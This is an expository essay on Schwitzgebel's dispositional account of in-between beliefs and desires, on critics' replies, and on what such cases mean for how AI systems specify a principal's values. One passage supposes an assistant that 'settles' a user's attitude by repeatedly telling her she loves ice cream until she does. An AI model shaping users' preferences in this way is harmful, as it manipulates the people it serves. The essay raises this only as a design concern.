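# Unsettled Beliefs and Desires, and How an Aligned System Should Treat Them

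## Attitudes, their ascription, and the specification of values

Suppose that a person greatly enjoys ice cream on some occasions and detests it on others, and that nothing explains the difference, such as grief or having already eaten too many sweets. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, uses this example to show how strongly people want to know whether she "really" likes ice cream, even though, in his view, a satisfying answer will not always exist. A plain yes or no would ignore how she reacts on some of those occasions.

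Schwitzgebel calls these in-between cases, because it is not quite right to say either that the person has the attitude or that she lacks it. Most of his examples concern belief, where philosophers have long argued over what it takes to believe something. The cases also matter to builders of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because a system that acts for someone has to work from some description of what that person wants. For example, a shopping assistant that orders this woman's groceries will either include ice cream or leave it out.

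### Attitudes and ascriptions

An attitude is a mental state such as believing, wanting or valuing something. The word once meant a bodily posture, and Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, recommends keeping a trace of that meaning by thinking of an attitude as a posture of the mind, which may be temporary or habitual. He uses the term broadly enough to include loving Tim, hating jazz, intending to move to Hawaii and valuing kindness over intelligence.

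Much of the philosophical literature deals with a narrower group, the propositional attitudes. A proposition is roughly what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and its German translation express the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form for reporting a propositional attitude as "S A that P", where S is the person, A the attitude and P the proposition. In "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life", Ahmed is the person and hoping is the attitude. Someone else might have a different attitude, such as fear, toward the same proposition.

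An ascription is a statement that someone has a certain attitude, such as "she wants to sell the house" or "she likes ice cream". It doesn't need to contain the word "that". The ascription is a piece of language, while the attitude it describes is a condition of a person. People don't need to separate the two in everyday talk, but the difference matters a lot when the ascription fits the attitude badly.

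Philosophers usually distinguish belief-like attitudes, such as believing, suspecting and expecting, from desire-like ones, such as desiring, wishing and hoping. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* also calls the first kind cognitive and the second conative. The usual way to distinguish them is by "direction of fit". Someone who believes that a shut shop is open has made a mistake, and her belief ought to change to match the world, but someone who merely wants the shop to be open has made no mistake of that kind. The two kinds of attitude together produce behaviour, so it is hard to infer either one from what a person does. For example, a man who leaves his umbrella at home may not believe that it will rain, or he may believe it and like getting wet.

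### Confidence and belief

Philosophers and economists often use numbers to represent how confident people are in their beliefs. On the usual scale, 0 means certainty that a proposition is false, 1 means certainty that it is true, and 0.5 means regarding the two as equally likely. One common way to determine the number uses bets. If a person thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed, her degree of belief that it is open is 0.75, and she should be willing to pay up to 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is open and nothing if it is closed.

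The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that makes some philosophers doubt that believing something, in the ordinary yes-or-no sense, is just a matter of being confident enough of it. A person with one ticket in a large, fair lottery may be 0.9999 confident that she will lose but still regard the matter as open, so it seems wrong to say she believes she will lose. Yet she may believe outright that her son is at school, with a confidence well below 0.9999. If both descriptions are right, no single level of confidence separates what she believes from what she does not.

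In-between cases are different again, and a number in the middle of the scale does not capture them. Schwitzgebel makes this point about belief. The people in his examples feel quite confident of one thing in some situations and quite confident of the opposite in others, rather than holding a steady confidence of, say, 0.6. The point also holds for desire, as the ice cream case shows. Averaging the woman's delight and disgust would give a figure close to indifference, which would wrongly describe her as someone who is lukewarm about every bowl.

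### Dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to do or undergo something when certain conditions hold. Salt, for example, is soluble in water even while it sits dry in a cupboard, because being soluble means tending to dissolve when placed in water. Schwitzgebel calls the placing in water the trigger and the dissolving the manifestation. As a rule of thumb, a thing has a disposition if the corresponding "if" statement is true of it. People have dispositions too. "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while she is asleep, provided she would run one under some conditions.

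Dispositions normally hold only if other things are equal. Someone disposed to interpret her colleagues' remarks charitably may fail to do so in a foul mood and still have the disposition. This is why the ice cream example has to rule out grief and having eaten too many sweets. If the woman refused ice cream only when she was full, her friends would say without hesitation that she likes it, and would excuse the refusals. In the example, her refusals have no such excuse. On Schwitzgebel's theory, having an attitude mainly means having the cluster of dispositions that people associate with it, and she has much of the cluster for liking ice cream but plainly lacks the rest.

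### Uncertain and indeterminate

Someone flips a fair coin, catches it and covers it with a hand. An onlooker does not know whether it landed heads, and may reasonably be half-confident that it did. But the coin has already landed one way, and lifting the hand will show which. The matter is uncertain in the sense that it has an answer the onlooker does not know.

A question is indeterminate when the facts do not settle it, so that even complete knowledge of them would not supply an answer. *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) introduces the idea with the remark "Sometimes, the facts run out" and the example of a patch of colour somewhere between red and orange. An onlooker can see the patch in good light and measure the light it reflects as finely as she pleases, but many people judge that it is neither definitely red nor definitely not red.

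It can take work to tell which kind of matter one is facing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes relative borderline cases, which one method of inquiry leaves open but another might settle, from absolute ones, which no possible method could settle. In its example, a mother cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese, so she calculates his body mass index. If the result is inconclusive, she can try a weight-for-height chart, which has gaps of its own. The boy is an absolute borderline case only if every possible test would leave the question open. Some cases that seem absolute turn out to be relative. For example, murder inquiries used to stall when the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints.

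The opposite mistake is to declare a matter indeterminate too soon. An anatomist can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage, though people treat the question as a joke. Similarly, the woman may detest only the brands of ice cream that contain a certain thickener, without anybody having noticed. Her attitude would then never have been in between, and an ordinary investigation would have shown this. Schwitzgebel makes a stronger claim about his own examples, which is that one could know everything about such a person and still be unable to classify her. Some philosophers would deny this, because they hold that even a borderline patch is either red or not red and that people just cannot find out which.

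AI systems do not reliably notice when a question about preferences lacks an answer. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested leading language models on a graded series of tasks about preferences and found that they systematically failed to tell determined instances from undetermined ones, even in verification tasks. The paper uses "indeterminacy" more broadly than this report does, to include questions left open only by missing information about what people prefer, and problems for which the standard methods of combining many people's preferences yield no solution. The experiment therefore does not show how models would handle the ice cream case, but it suggests that a designer cannot count on a model to recognise such a case.

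### Why a system needs a description

Value specification means stating or learning what a person wants or values in a form an AI system can act on. Taylor (2016) takes the name from earlier work by Soares and Fallenstein and describes it as specifying intended goals as objective functions. An objective function is a rule that scores possible outcomes so that a system can look for the one with the best score.

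Developers do this in several ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a model on people's rankings of its outputs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pioneered Constitutional AI, which relies on written principles. Other researchers infer a person's goals from her behavior, or build "assistance games", in which the system treats the person's goals as unknown and estimates them as the two interact. Spizzirri (2025) argues in *The Specification Trap* that all four methods assume that some formal object, whether a scoring function or a set of principles, can capture human values.

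A system's principal is the person on whose behalf it acts. Any instruction leaves gaps, which the system has to fill with some view of what the principal would want. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, asks the model to interpret the principal's immediate desires neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, a user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from. The model should also consider the deeper goals behind a request and the background standards that the user would probably never think to mention, such as staying in the programming language already in use. But it should not assume too much about what the user "really" wants, and it should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

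Anthropic's guidance is easiest to follow when there is something definite for the model to find, and much work in the field assumes there is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes and rejects a dominant view that a system is aligned with a single principal if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible. This view usually assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options the person either prefers one or ranks them as equal. If preferences are incomplete, the person has no ranking for some pair of options, not even a tie. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, likewise reports that existing approaches assume a person with fixed, stable and consistent preferences.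 It adds that actual preferences change over time and with context, and sometimes contradict one another.

### Changing the word or changing the head

Suppose Harry has lost some of his hair, and it is indeterminate whether he is bald. Williams remarks that a person can change the status of the sentence "Harry is bald" by altering what its words mean, but that changing whether it is indeterminate that Harry is bald would require doing something to Harry's head. For example, redefining "bald" as having fewer than 50,000 hairs would make the sentence definitely true or definitely false, whereas shaving Harry would make him definitely bald in the original sense of the word.

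The same two remedies apply to attitudes. Sharpening the description means adopting one precise reading of a person's attitude without changing her. The shopping assistant might count her as liking ice cream if she enjoys it more than half the times she eats it. Settling the attitude means changing the person until her attitude is definite. The assistant might offer her ice cream only when she is likely to enjoy it, until the disgust fades, or keep telling her that she is an ice cream lover until she becomes one. Either way, her customer profile gets the same entry, "likes ice cream". A system that checks only whether it has satisfied her stated preferences will miss the difference. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the closely related worry that if AI alignment in general means only satisfying expressed preferences, it cannot distinguish systems that respect human agency from systems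 that win compliance by shaping what people come to want.

Sharpening a vague term has its own problem, because it can change the subject. If someone cuts one head off a two-headed man, has she decapitated him? A speaker can stipulate that "decapitate" means "remove a head" and answer yes, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in its entry on vagueness, the speaker is then talking about something that merely sounds like decapitation. People can have good reasons for such stipulations, which they judge by simplicity, fruitfulness and fit with existing usage. The assistant's rule of "more than half the time" might serve very well for ordering groceries, but it would still be a rule that someone chose, and the assistant would be wrong to report it as a discovery about the woman.

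The two remedies can also overlap. Schwitzgebel observes that people not only ask one another for definite answers but also put social pressure on one another to fit the familiar patterns. The pressure is light for desires about ice cream and stronger for more significant desires. A description adopted for convenience may therefore change the person it describes, especially if she often hears it from a system she relies on.

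Several questions follow, some of them more about minds and language than about machines. How do in-between cases arise, and could a person whose behaviour is mixed still have a definite but hidden belief or desire? If not, what should one say about the truth of an ascription such as "she likes ice cream"? Can theories of vagueness, such as supervaluationism, which considers every acceptable way of making a vague term precise, be extended from colours and baldness to beliefs and desires? Other questions are practical ones for the designer of an AI system. What goes wrong when a method of value specification requires a definite entry where the person has no definite attitude? How should a system choose when its principal wants an action on one reasonable interpretation of her attitudes and opposes it on another? If it asks her, will her reply report an attitude she already had or create a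 new one? Should the system sometimes refuse to make her attitudes more definite than they are, even if she would prefer that it did?

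## The dispositional account and its in-between cases

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle described what it is to believe that ice is dangerously thin. The believer tells herself and others without hesitation that the ice is thin, agrees when they say so, objects when they deny it, and draws conclusions from it. She also tends to skate cautiously, shudder, imagine possible accidents, and warn other skaters. Ryle called a state like this a multi-track disposition, meaning a tendency to do many different kinds of thing.

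Someone can have part of such a state without the rest. A skater might say firmly that the ice is thin, and argue with friends who doubt it, yet head for the middle of the pond without fear. Schwitzgebel's *In-Between Believing* (2001) argued that mixed states of this general kind are common and that an account in Ryle's style might make sense of them. He developed the account in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), the source of the ice cream example.

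Readers usually class Ryle as a behaviourist, someone who wants to translate all talk about the mind into talk about outward behaviour. Roderick Chisholm raised a difficulty for that project. A man may believe that his aunt will arrive at the railway station in twenty-five minutes, but he will set off to meet her only if he wants to pick her up and has a roughly correct idea of how to get there. Any list of the behaviour that goes with a belief therefore has to mention other beliefs and desires. Schwitzgebel can accept this because he wants to say when a particular person can properly be described as believing something, not to translate talk about belief into other terms. His answer can therefore mention her other beliefs, her wishes and her conscious experience. Galen Strawson imagined creatures that have beliefs about the weather but are constitutionally unable to act on them. Behaviourists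 have trouble explaining how such creatures could have beliefs. On the dispositional account they can still be believers, because they have the feelings and trains of thought that go with such beliefs, and their inability to act excuses the missing behaviour.

### The stereotype

A stereotype, in this account, is a cluster of properties that people tend to associate with a thing or a kind of thing. Stripes and four legs belong to the stereotype of a tiger, though a three-legged tiger is still a tiger. A dispositional stereotype consists entirely of dispositions. The stereotype for being hot-tempered includes dispositions to respond angrily to minor provocations and to cool off slowly after a fight, and a person who fits it well enough is hot-tempered. Schwitzgebel proposes that believing something works in much the same way.

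His standard example is a man named Joe who believes that there is beer in his fridge. Some of the dispositions that go with this belief are behavioural. Joe will say that there is beer in his fridge if the subject comes up, go to the fridge when he wants a beer, and offer one to a thirsty guest. Others are phenomenal, meaning that they are dispositions to have conscious experiences. Joe will feel surprised, and not just look surprised, if he opens the door and finds no beer. There are also cognitive dispositions, such as a readiness to conclude that there is beer in the house. Some dispositions mix these categories. If the beer seemed to have run out, Joe might search the fridge anxiously, which involves both behaviour and feeling.

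Nobody has written out the whole list, and it has no obvious end. A stereotype also doesn't need to have been used before. Probably no one has considered what it would be like to believe that Ed's bowling ball is stuffed with custard, but most people could say at once how such a believer would act and what she would expect if the ball cracked. People's lists also differ somewhat, as their ideas of a typical chair do. Schwitzgebel admits that two observers with different stereotypes could therefore give different answers about the same person and both be right. He thinks this is harmless because they would still agree about the person's dispositions and differ only in how they summarise them. In a blog post, *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), he also allows scientists to construct the stereotype instead of leaving it to everyday psychology.

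Someone who has every disposition in the stereotype believes that there is beer in the fridge, and someone who has none does not. In between, it is more apt to say that a person believes it the more of the dispositions she has and the more central those are to the stereotype. Being ready to say that there is beer in the fridge is presumably more central than being ready to search anxiously for it. But no single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Even silently agreeing with the sentence "there is beer in my fridge" is not sufficient, because people sometimes agree with sentences they don't really understand, or agree while deceiving themselves.

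Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, asked how anyone could measure a "proportion" of dispositions if their number is not finite. He is right that there is no fraction to calculate. But people can judge which of two men is more hot-tempered without counting anything, and the dispositional account needs only rough comparisons like this. As a result, it does not specify a point at which believing begins.

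### Excused and unexcused deviations

Joe may believe that there is beer in his fridge and not say so, perhaps because he wants to keep it for himself, because speaking would set off a bomb, or because he has momentarily blacked out. It is still accurate to say that he has the belief. Schwitzgebel calls such failures excused, because the dispositions in a stereotype hold only if other things are equal, and here they are not. But suppose a guest asks for a beer and Joe says he has none, although he has understood the question, is not being threatened and is not lying. This deviation may well be unexcused, and the natural conclusion is that he doesn't realise the beer is there.

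Schwitzgebel decides that very little is added by a rule excusing deviations that stay within a narrow range of circumstances. The rule does separate Joe, who goes back to fitting the stereotype when the danger passes, from the man who sincerely denies having beer, who will probably deviate in other ways too. But it more or less repeats what people mean when they say that a generalisation holds other things being equal. The assessor still has to judge how far the deviation is likely to spread and how much it matters in the circumstances where it occurs. Similarly, scientists can say that rivers erode the outside bank at a bend without first listing everything that might prevent the erosion, such as ice.

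Rowbottom tested the 2001 version of the account on Ryle's skater. Suppose a man skates warily, shudders and privately tells himself that the ice is thin, but doesn't warn anyone or contradict people who say it is safe. He could be a prankster who is sure the ice is thin and hopes to see someone fall through, even though his mixed dispositions might make him seem in between. Rowbottom concedes that the later discussion of excuses addresses this case. The prankster stays silent because of a wish that is compatible with the belief, just as Joe stays silent because he is stingy.

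Not every failure to fit a stereotype can count as excused, however, or one could say that Joe believes the beer is there whatever he did. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), Schwitzgebel uses this to argue that there must be in-between cases. No law of nature guarantees that a person with enough of the dispositions to make an ascription tempting will have all the others too, apart from excused gaps. Some people will therefore have only part of the set, in many different combinations, and there seems to be no sharp line at which believing begins. He thinks that rival theories of belief should accept something similar, since they also require a believer's states to play roles that a state can play in part. How common in-between cases are is an empirical question.

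### The ascriber's context

Suppose Joe knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't think that Budweiser is a type of beer. Saying that Joe believes there is beer in the fridge would mislead a guest who wants to know whether Joe will offer him one, but it would be a fairly natural thing to tell a flatmate who wants to know whether Joe has noticed the cans. Schwitzgebel gives a similar example of a child who has memorised for a test that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but is unsure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. Someone predicting her score on a quiz about dates might say that she believes the Pilgrims landed there in 1620, though the same description would be wrong in other conversations.

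The child's state of mind doesn't change, but the dispositions that matter to the people talking about her vary from one conversation to the next, and so does the short description that serves them best. Schwitzgebel suspects that philosophers sometimes disagree about puzzling cases because they have different contexts in mind without noticing.

### Ellen and Geraldine

Ellen is twenty and studied Spanish for four years at school, where she learned words such as "mesa", "niña", "oreja" and "vaca". If asked whether all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, she will readily and sincerely agree. So far she resembles Joe, who readily says that there is beer in his fridge. But Ellen has also come across words such as "anarquista", which are masculine when the anarchist is a man, and she uses them correctly. Someone who fully accepted the rule would presumably get them wrong, or at least feel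 that something was wrong. Ellen would also reject the rule if one of these words came to mind as a counterexample, though in most circumstances none would.

Schwitzgebel says that the right short answer depends on why one is asking. One can say that Ellen believes the rule if the question is which side she would take in a debate about it, but not if the question is whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in conversation. The most careful answer describes her mix of dispositions. He classes her case as unreflective inconsistency, since she has not connected the relevant things she knows. He supposes that with enough reflection she would come to believe that not all such nouns are feminine, but this leaves open how to describe her now.

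Geraldine's teenage son Adam smokes marijuana. Over lunch she criticizes a friend's parenting because the friend's daughter uses drugs, and sincerely denies that Adam has any such problem. She defends him just as sincerely when her husband worries. But when Adam comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she feels afraid and suspicious, and when she accuses him, she sees through his denials. In some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes, and in others she would sincerely take it back.

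Ellen's statements about the rule mostly point one way, and her use of particular words points the other. Geraldine sometimes says that Adam smokes and sometimes that he doesn't, and her feelings and inferences also go both ways. When Joe tells a guest that he has no beer, we can excuse the denial because he is lying and goes on thinking about the beer. Geraldine isn't lying to her friend, so we can't excuse her denial in the same way and conclude that she believes Adam smokes.

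Geraldine's belief doesn't simply change with her situation, because she has conflicting dispositions at the same time. Schwitzgebel asks what she believes while she is working intensely on a client's account and not thinking about Adam at all. People don't normally lose their beliefs when they turn to something else, and Joe still believes that there is beer in the fridge while he is at the office. At her desk, Geraldine is disposed both to deny that Adam smokes if her friend telephones and to be suspicious if Adam comes in late that night.

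### Other kinds of mismatch

The 2001 paper used three other people as examples, whom Rowbottom describes in his reply. One is Konstantin, who lived across the hall from Schwitzgebel in his first year at university. Schwitzgebel fully believed then that Konstantin had a certain surname, and he expects to have forgotten Konstantin altogether by the age of eighty. In the years between, he will recall the name in some contexts and not in others, and it seems odd to say that the belief disappears at a particular moment. The mismatch here comes from partial forgetting. Rowbottom objects that even the first-year student would have failed to recall the name if he had been blind drunk, so this standard would make every belief in-between. But extreme drunkenness is a good candidate for an excuse, much like Joe's blackout. A sober man who needs more and more prompting as the years pass has no excuse.

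Roshini, a schoolteacher, lists the low prime numbers correctly but sometimes defines "prime" in a way that includes 1. Like Ellen, she states a rule that does not match how she handles examples. Rowbottom thinks she merely has inconsistent beliefs, as even brilliant people do. That describes her well if she is firmly committed to the definition. But she would revise it as soon as someone pressed her, which is a reason to doubt that she fully believes it.

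Antonio's view of God changes with his mood. He feels sure that God exists in some settings, such as a church service, and equally sure that God doesn't exist in others. Rowbottom replies that strength of feeling is a poor guide to belief, since people feel hardly anything about what they take for granted. This is a fair objection to relying on Antonio's feelings alone. He is a more convincing example of in-between belief if his decisions and inferences change along with his feelings.

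Schwitzgebel added the case of Juliet in 2010. She is a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence, and who argues sincerely and well that all races are equally intelligent. Yet black students never look bright to her on the first day of term, and an insightful comment surprises her more when it comes from a black student than from others. The bias affects her grading. She may know all this about herself and be trying to change. Her considered judgement conflicts with her spontaneous reactions and with many of her judgements about individuals. Kaipeng is a similar case. He has accepted the Stoics' arguments that death is not bad, but he trembles on the battlefield.

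Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his route to work will be closed for a month. He understands at once that he must go another way, but he drives towards the bridge on each of the next two mornings and forgets to allow extra time. He can recall the closure when something reminds him, but otherwise he fails to act on it. One objection is that Ben surely knows that the bridge is closed, and most philosophers hold that knowing something requires believing it. Schwitzgebel prefers to give up this requirement. He suggests that knowledge is a capacity, which Ben has all along, while belief is a tendency, which Ben has only in part. He also grants that Ben may briefly believe the bridge is closed when he reads the email, if all his dispositions line up for a moment.

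### The "no further facts" argument

Schwitzgebel asks the reader to suppose that everything about Geraldine is known, including how she would act, feel and reason in every situation. Even then, he says, one could not classify her as either believing or failing to believe that Adam smokes. He explicitly rejects the argument that there is no fact about what she really believes because nobody can find out. That argument is bad because a covered coin has still landed heads or tails, even if nobody can see which.

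His reason comes from the account. If believing something is just matching a stereotype to an appropriate degree, a full description of where Geraldine matches it and where she does not covers everything relevant to her belief. In his words, "There are no further facts to report." The 2010 paper gives the example of a woman who is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. Someone who knew this about her in full detail, and then asked whether she was "really" honest, would not be asking for any more information about her.

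Much therefore depends on whether belief is like honesty in this respect. Schwitzgebel later called his view "superficial", meaning that it identifies having an attitude with a pattern in what a person does, feels and thinks. A deep account instead identifies it with something that explains the pattern, such as a brain state. He supports the superficial view with two imaginary cases. In the first, Andi has whatever deep condition a theorist considers sufficient for believing that giraffes are born six feet tall, but she says they are probably born no more than three feet tall and is surprised when a zookeeper tells her otherwise. In the second, visitors from the star Beta Hydri lack whatever deep condition the theorist requires for valuing molybdenum, but they gladly trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, daydream about going home loaded with it and feel pleasure when they get some.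 Schwitzgebel expects most people to say that Andi lacks the belief and that the visitors do value molybdenum more than gold.

Those verdicts are plausible, but they don't quite settle Geraldine's case, because Andi's dispositions are consistent, and so are the visitors'. Someone could agree that consistent dispositions outweigh anything underlying them, and still think that something underlying them might decide the matter when the dispositions are mixed, as Geraldine's are.

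Schwitzgebel's other reason is practical, and it explains why the possibility of a hidden tie-breaker does not much trouble him. He doubts that there is one correct theory of what belief is, just as an ace is the highest card only in some games. He would rather ask which way of talking about belief serves people best. If "belief" meant only what a person sincerely judges to be true, Juliet could congratulate herself on her egalitarian beliefs while her students put up with her biased grading. He wants the word to cover how people live as well as what they say. This is a good reason to describe Juliet's reactions in full, but a weaker reason to think that nothing else about her could settle what she believes, because a useful way of talking might still leave something out.

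### Desiring, loving and valuing

Schwitzgebel's *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2013) extends the account to attitudes in general. He says that to have an attitude is mainly to match its stereotype, though some attitudes have further conditions. A person can't know something false, for example, and perhaps she can't have marital love for a man who is dead. Valuing one's marriage is partly being disposed to say so, to spend time ungrudgingly on working through tensions, to be willing to compromise one's career, and to be alarmed if one's spouse seems to be drifting away. Loving baseball includes enjoying the games and looking forward to the season. Even wanting a plum rather than a peach involves a large pattern of actions and reactions, though most of it concerns what the person would do if things were different.

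Desires and values can be in between for the same reason beliefs can. Alfred owes part of his career to Bertie, an older manager who did him many undeserved favours and later had to retire in embarrassing circumstances. Alfred sincerely tells his spouse that he is grateful, and he can sometimes make himself feel it by dwelling on the past. At other times he resents the connection and thinks he would have risen without help. He would react gratefully if Bertie turned up looking rumpled and insecure, but not if Bertie looked sleek and confident. A second version of Juliet warmly maintains that people of all races are equally beautiful, but on the beach she spontaneously admires mostly white bathers. Schwitzgebel answers "kind of" both to whether Alfred is grateful and to whether Juliet finds all the races equally beautiful. In the 2010 paper he says much the same about himself. He sincerely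 claims to value family over work, yet he leaves early for the office, comes home late, and is more elated by his rising prestige than by his son's successes at school.

Such cases may be harder to dismiss when they involve desire. Ellen has made a mistake, so a critic can say she is just confused and has yet to reach a definite belief. But the woman who sometimes loves ice cream and sometimes detests it need not have overlooked any fact or drawn any bad inference. Schwitzgebel notes that reason constrains the stereotypes for desires less strictly than those for beliefs, so social pressure can shape them more. If he is right, careful reasoning may not lead her to any particular answer. The contrast with belief is weaker for values, which often depend on beliefs that can be mistaken, and for gratitude, since Alfred himself thinks he ought to feel it, so plain tastes are probably the best examples.

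In the 2013 paper, Schwitzgebel also suggests that being in between "might even be our usual condition". In 2002 he had said that stereotypes of belief would have little purpose if people like Ellen and Geraldine were the norm. The two remarks are compatible if most people deviate only mildly from the stereotypes, so that the stereotypes remain useful as approximations. They would be hard to reconcile if most people were as divided as Geraldine.

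A momentary thought can also give a false impression of an attitude. Schwitzgebel uses the word "wraith" for a thought that has the feel of an attitude but hardly any of the dispositions, as when a worried person tells herself that everything will be fine. A man may profess love with complete sincerity while having little more than a wraith of it. If he had about half the dispositions, his love would be an in-between case.

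### Overlapping stereotypes and later work

Schwitzgebel once had a nineteen-year-old neighbour, whom he calls Ethan, with a new pickup truck and no money for a four-year university. If Ethan generally puts the truck first in his choices and feelings, we could say that he wants it more than the education, values it more, or believes that it matters more. These descriptions differ only slightly, because the stereotypes for wanting, valuing and believing share most of their dispositions. A person who is in between on one will often be in between on the others, and it may be unclear which attitude to call unsettled.

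The beliefs of a single person overlap in the same way. Schwitzgebel returns to the fridge example in a November 2025 blog post, *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*. Cynthia believes there are a few beers in her fridge. She presumably also believes there are fewer than 100 bottles, fewer than 101, and so on without end. If each belief required its own stored representation, she would need infinitely many. Theorists who think of beliefs as stored representations therefore distinguish core beliefs, which the mind stores, from tacit ones, which it can quickly derive.

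Schwitzgebel finds no evidence for a sharp division between stored and derived beliefs. It is unclear, for example, whether Cynthia stores "there's beer in the fridge" and derives that there is Lucky Lager, her brand, or the other way round. Counting everything a person can quickly derive as a belief also includes too much. Anyone who knows that a number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3 can quickly work out that 112 is not, but most people have no belief about 112 until they do the sum. The dispositional account doesn't need the division to explain Cynthia's beliefs. Surprise at an empty fridge is part of the stereotypes for many of these beliefs, and she fits the stereotypes gradually less well as the descriptions of what she believes become more contrived.

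In 2002 Schwitzgebel offered the dispositional account as a supplement to theories of stored representations, and expected each to be more useful in some contexts. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, a chapter published in 2026, argues that philosophers should accept the dispositional account in place of those theories. Besides the problem of tacit belief, he argues that representational theories make it difficult to identify which particular representations cause a given action or inference, and to model gradual changes of belief and in-between cases.

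## Whether in-between cases hide a definite belief

*Managing Mismatch Between Belief and Behavior* (Tumulty 2014) distinguishes puzzles that disappear once people know a little more from puzzles that persist, using examples like this one. Frances knows how much it matters to her friend Harry that people remember his birthday. All winter she could have told anyone who asked that it falls on 13 April, but when the day comes she doesn't call him or send anything. If Harry had badly offended her a few days earlier and she had decided that he didn't deserve a greeting, learning this would resolve the puzzle about what she believed. But if there was no quarrel and she just had too much work, it is harder to say whether, on 14 April, she still believes that his birthday is on the 13th.

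Schwitzgebel's "no further facts" argument concerns cases that remain puzzling. His critics think he stops looking for an explanation too early, and that something more definite explains the mixed dispositions, such as a shifting degree of confidence or a pair of stored beliefs. If they are right, careful inquiry might reveal what Geraldine really believes about her son, even though her friends and therapist cannot tell.

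### A degree of belief that shifts

In some situations Geraldine is confident that Adam smokes marijuana, and in others she is confident that he doesn't, rather than being steadily 60 per cent sure. Rowbottom replies that degrees of belief can still account for people like her, because a degree of belief depends on background information. He writes D(p, B) for a person's degree of belief in p given background information B. Someone can consistently have D(p, B) = 0 and D(p, B1) = 1, where B1 is the information she has in a different situation. He quotes the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who held that people who learn something new move to the probability they already gave the event on the supposition that they would learn this, rather than correcting their old opinion. Similarly, Geraldine might think it very unlikely that Adam smokes, but very likely if he comes home late with bloodshot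 eyes.

This describes part of her evening well, since bloodshot eyes are evidence. But if she had simply updated on what she saw, she should still be confident the next day when she has lunch with her friend, yet she is disposed to deny the problem as sincerely as before.

Rowbottom's extreme figures make the difficulty exact. Suppose that D(p, B) = 0, and let E be any further observation that she does not rule out. By the usual rule for conditional probability,

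D(p, B and E) = D(p and E, B) ÷ D(E, B).

The numerator cannot be larger than D(p, B), which is 0, so the result is also 0. Adding information to B can therefore never raise her degree of belief to 1, so B1 must lack something that B contains. Figures such as 0.05 and 0.95 avoid this result, but to get back from 0.95 to 0.05, Geraldine would still need either new evidence that Adam is innocent or some way of losing touch with the evidence she already had. His example is consistent, but applying it to Geraldine requires explaining why her information comes and goes.

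Rowbottom also considers a version in which Antonio's information stays the same, but his willingness to bet on God's existence rises and falls with his mood alone. Bayesians, who hold that rational people revise their confidence by conditional probabilities, don't allow for such changes. But Rowbottom rejects Bayesianism. He thinks the example shows only that degrees of belief can be very unstable, and he suggests that in-between believing may just be having a degree of belief that is highly sensitive to context.

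This proposal is better than a steady 0.6, but it gives up the idea that one number could settle what a person believes. Suppose Geraldine's degree of belief is 0.3 while she works on her client's account. A neighbour who has met Adam twice might also be at 0.3, and stay there whatever his mood or company. Geraldine's confidence, unlike his, would change with her situation. To describe that, one has to state how confident she would be in each situation she might be in, which comes close to listing her dispositions. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, make a related objection to any account on which beliefs appear only when prompted. Something about the person beforehand must explain why one prompt works and another does not, and a description of her mind should include it.

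Rowbottom asks whether the belief behind his thin-ice prankster's mixed behaviour might just be a degree of confidence and some way of updating it. This seems right for the prankster, but his wish to see someone fall through the ice removes the puzzle, as Harry's offence does. Geraldine may also want her son not to be using drugs. That could explain her mixed reactions, but it wouldn't show which of them express her belief.

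### Stored beliefs and failures of access

Representationalists think of beliefs as stored representations available for use in reasoning, and they often use the metaphor of a "belief box" that either contains a given representation or doesn't. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, Schwitzgebel attributes a thesis he calls Discreteness to the stronger versions of this view, such as Jerry Fodor's and Eric Mandelbaum's. According to Discreteness, in standard cases a representation is either present in a cognitive system or absent from it, and is never, for example, 23 per cent present. If so, in most in-between cases the representation is definitely present or definitely absent, even if it is hard to tell which.

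Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that representationalists can explain in-between cases well. They use Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's distinction between failures of storage, where the mind does not contain the representation, and failures of access, where it does but the process that produced the behaviour could not reach it. Access might fail because of mental load, or because the representation is available only to certain specialised systems. Someone's failure to act on a belief therefore does not show that she lacks it.

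Moore and Botterill then sort Schwitzgebel's examples by what they think explains each one. They treat the half-forgotten Konstantin as a case of blocked access. Twenty years after university, a man may be unable to produce the name but still pick it out of a list, or correct someone who gets it slightly wrong. They infer that his brain still stores it. This is a good explanation, and it gives a definite answer for many of the years in which Schwitzgebel would call the belief in between. It can also be tested by giving the man better prompts.

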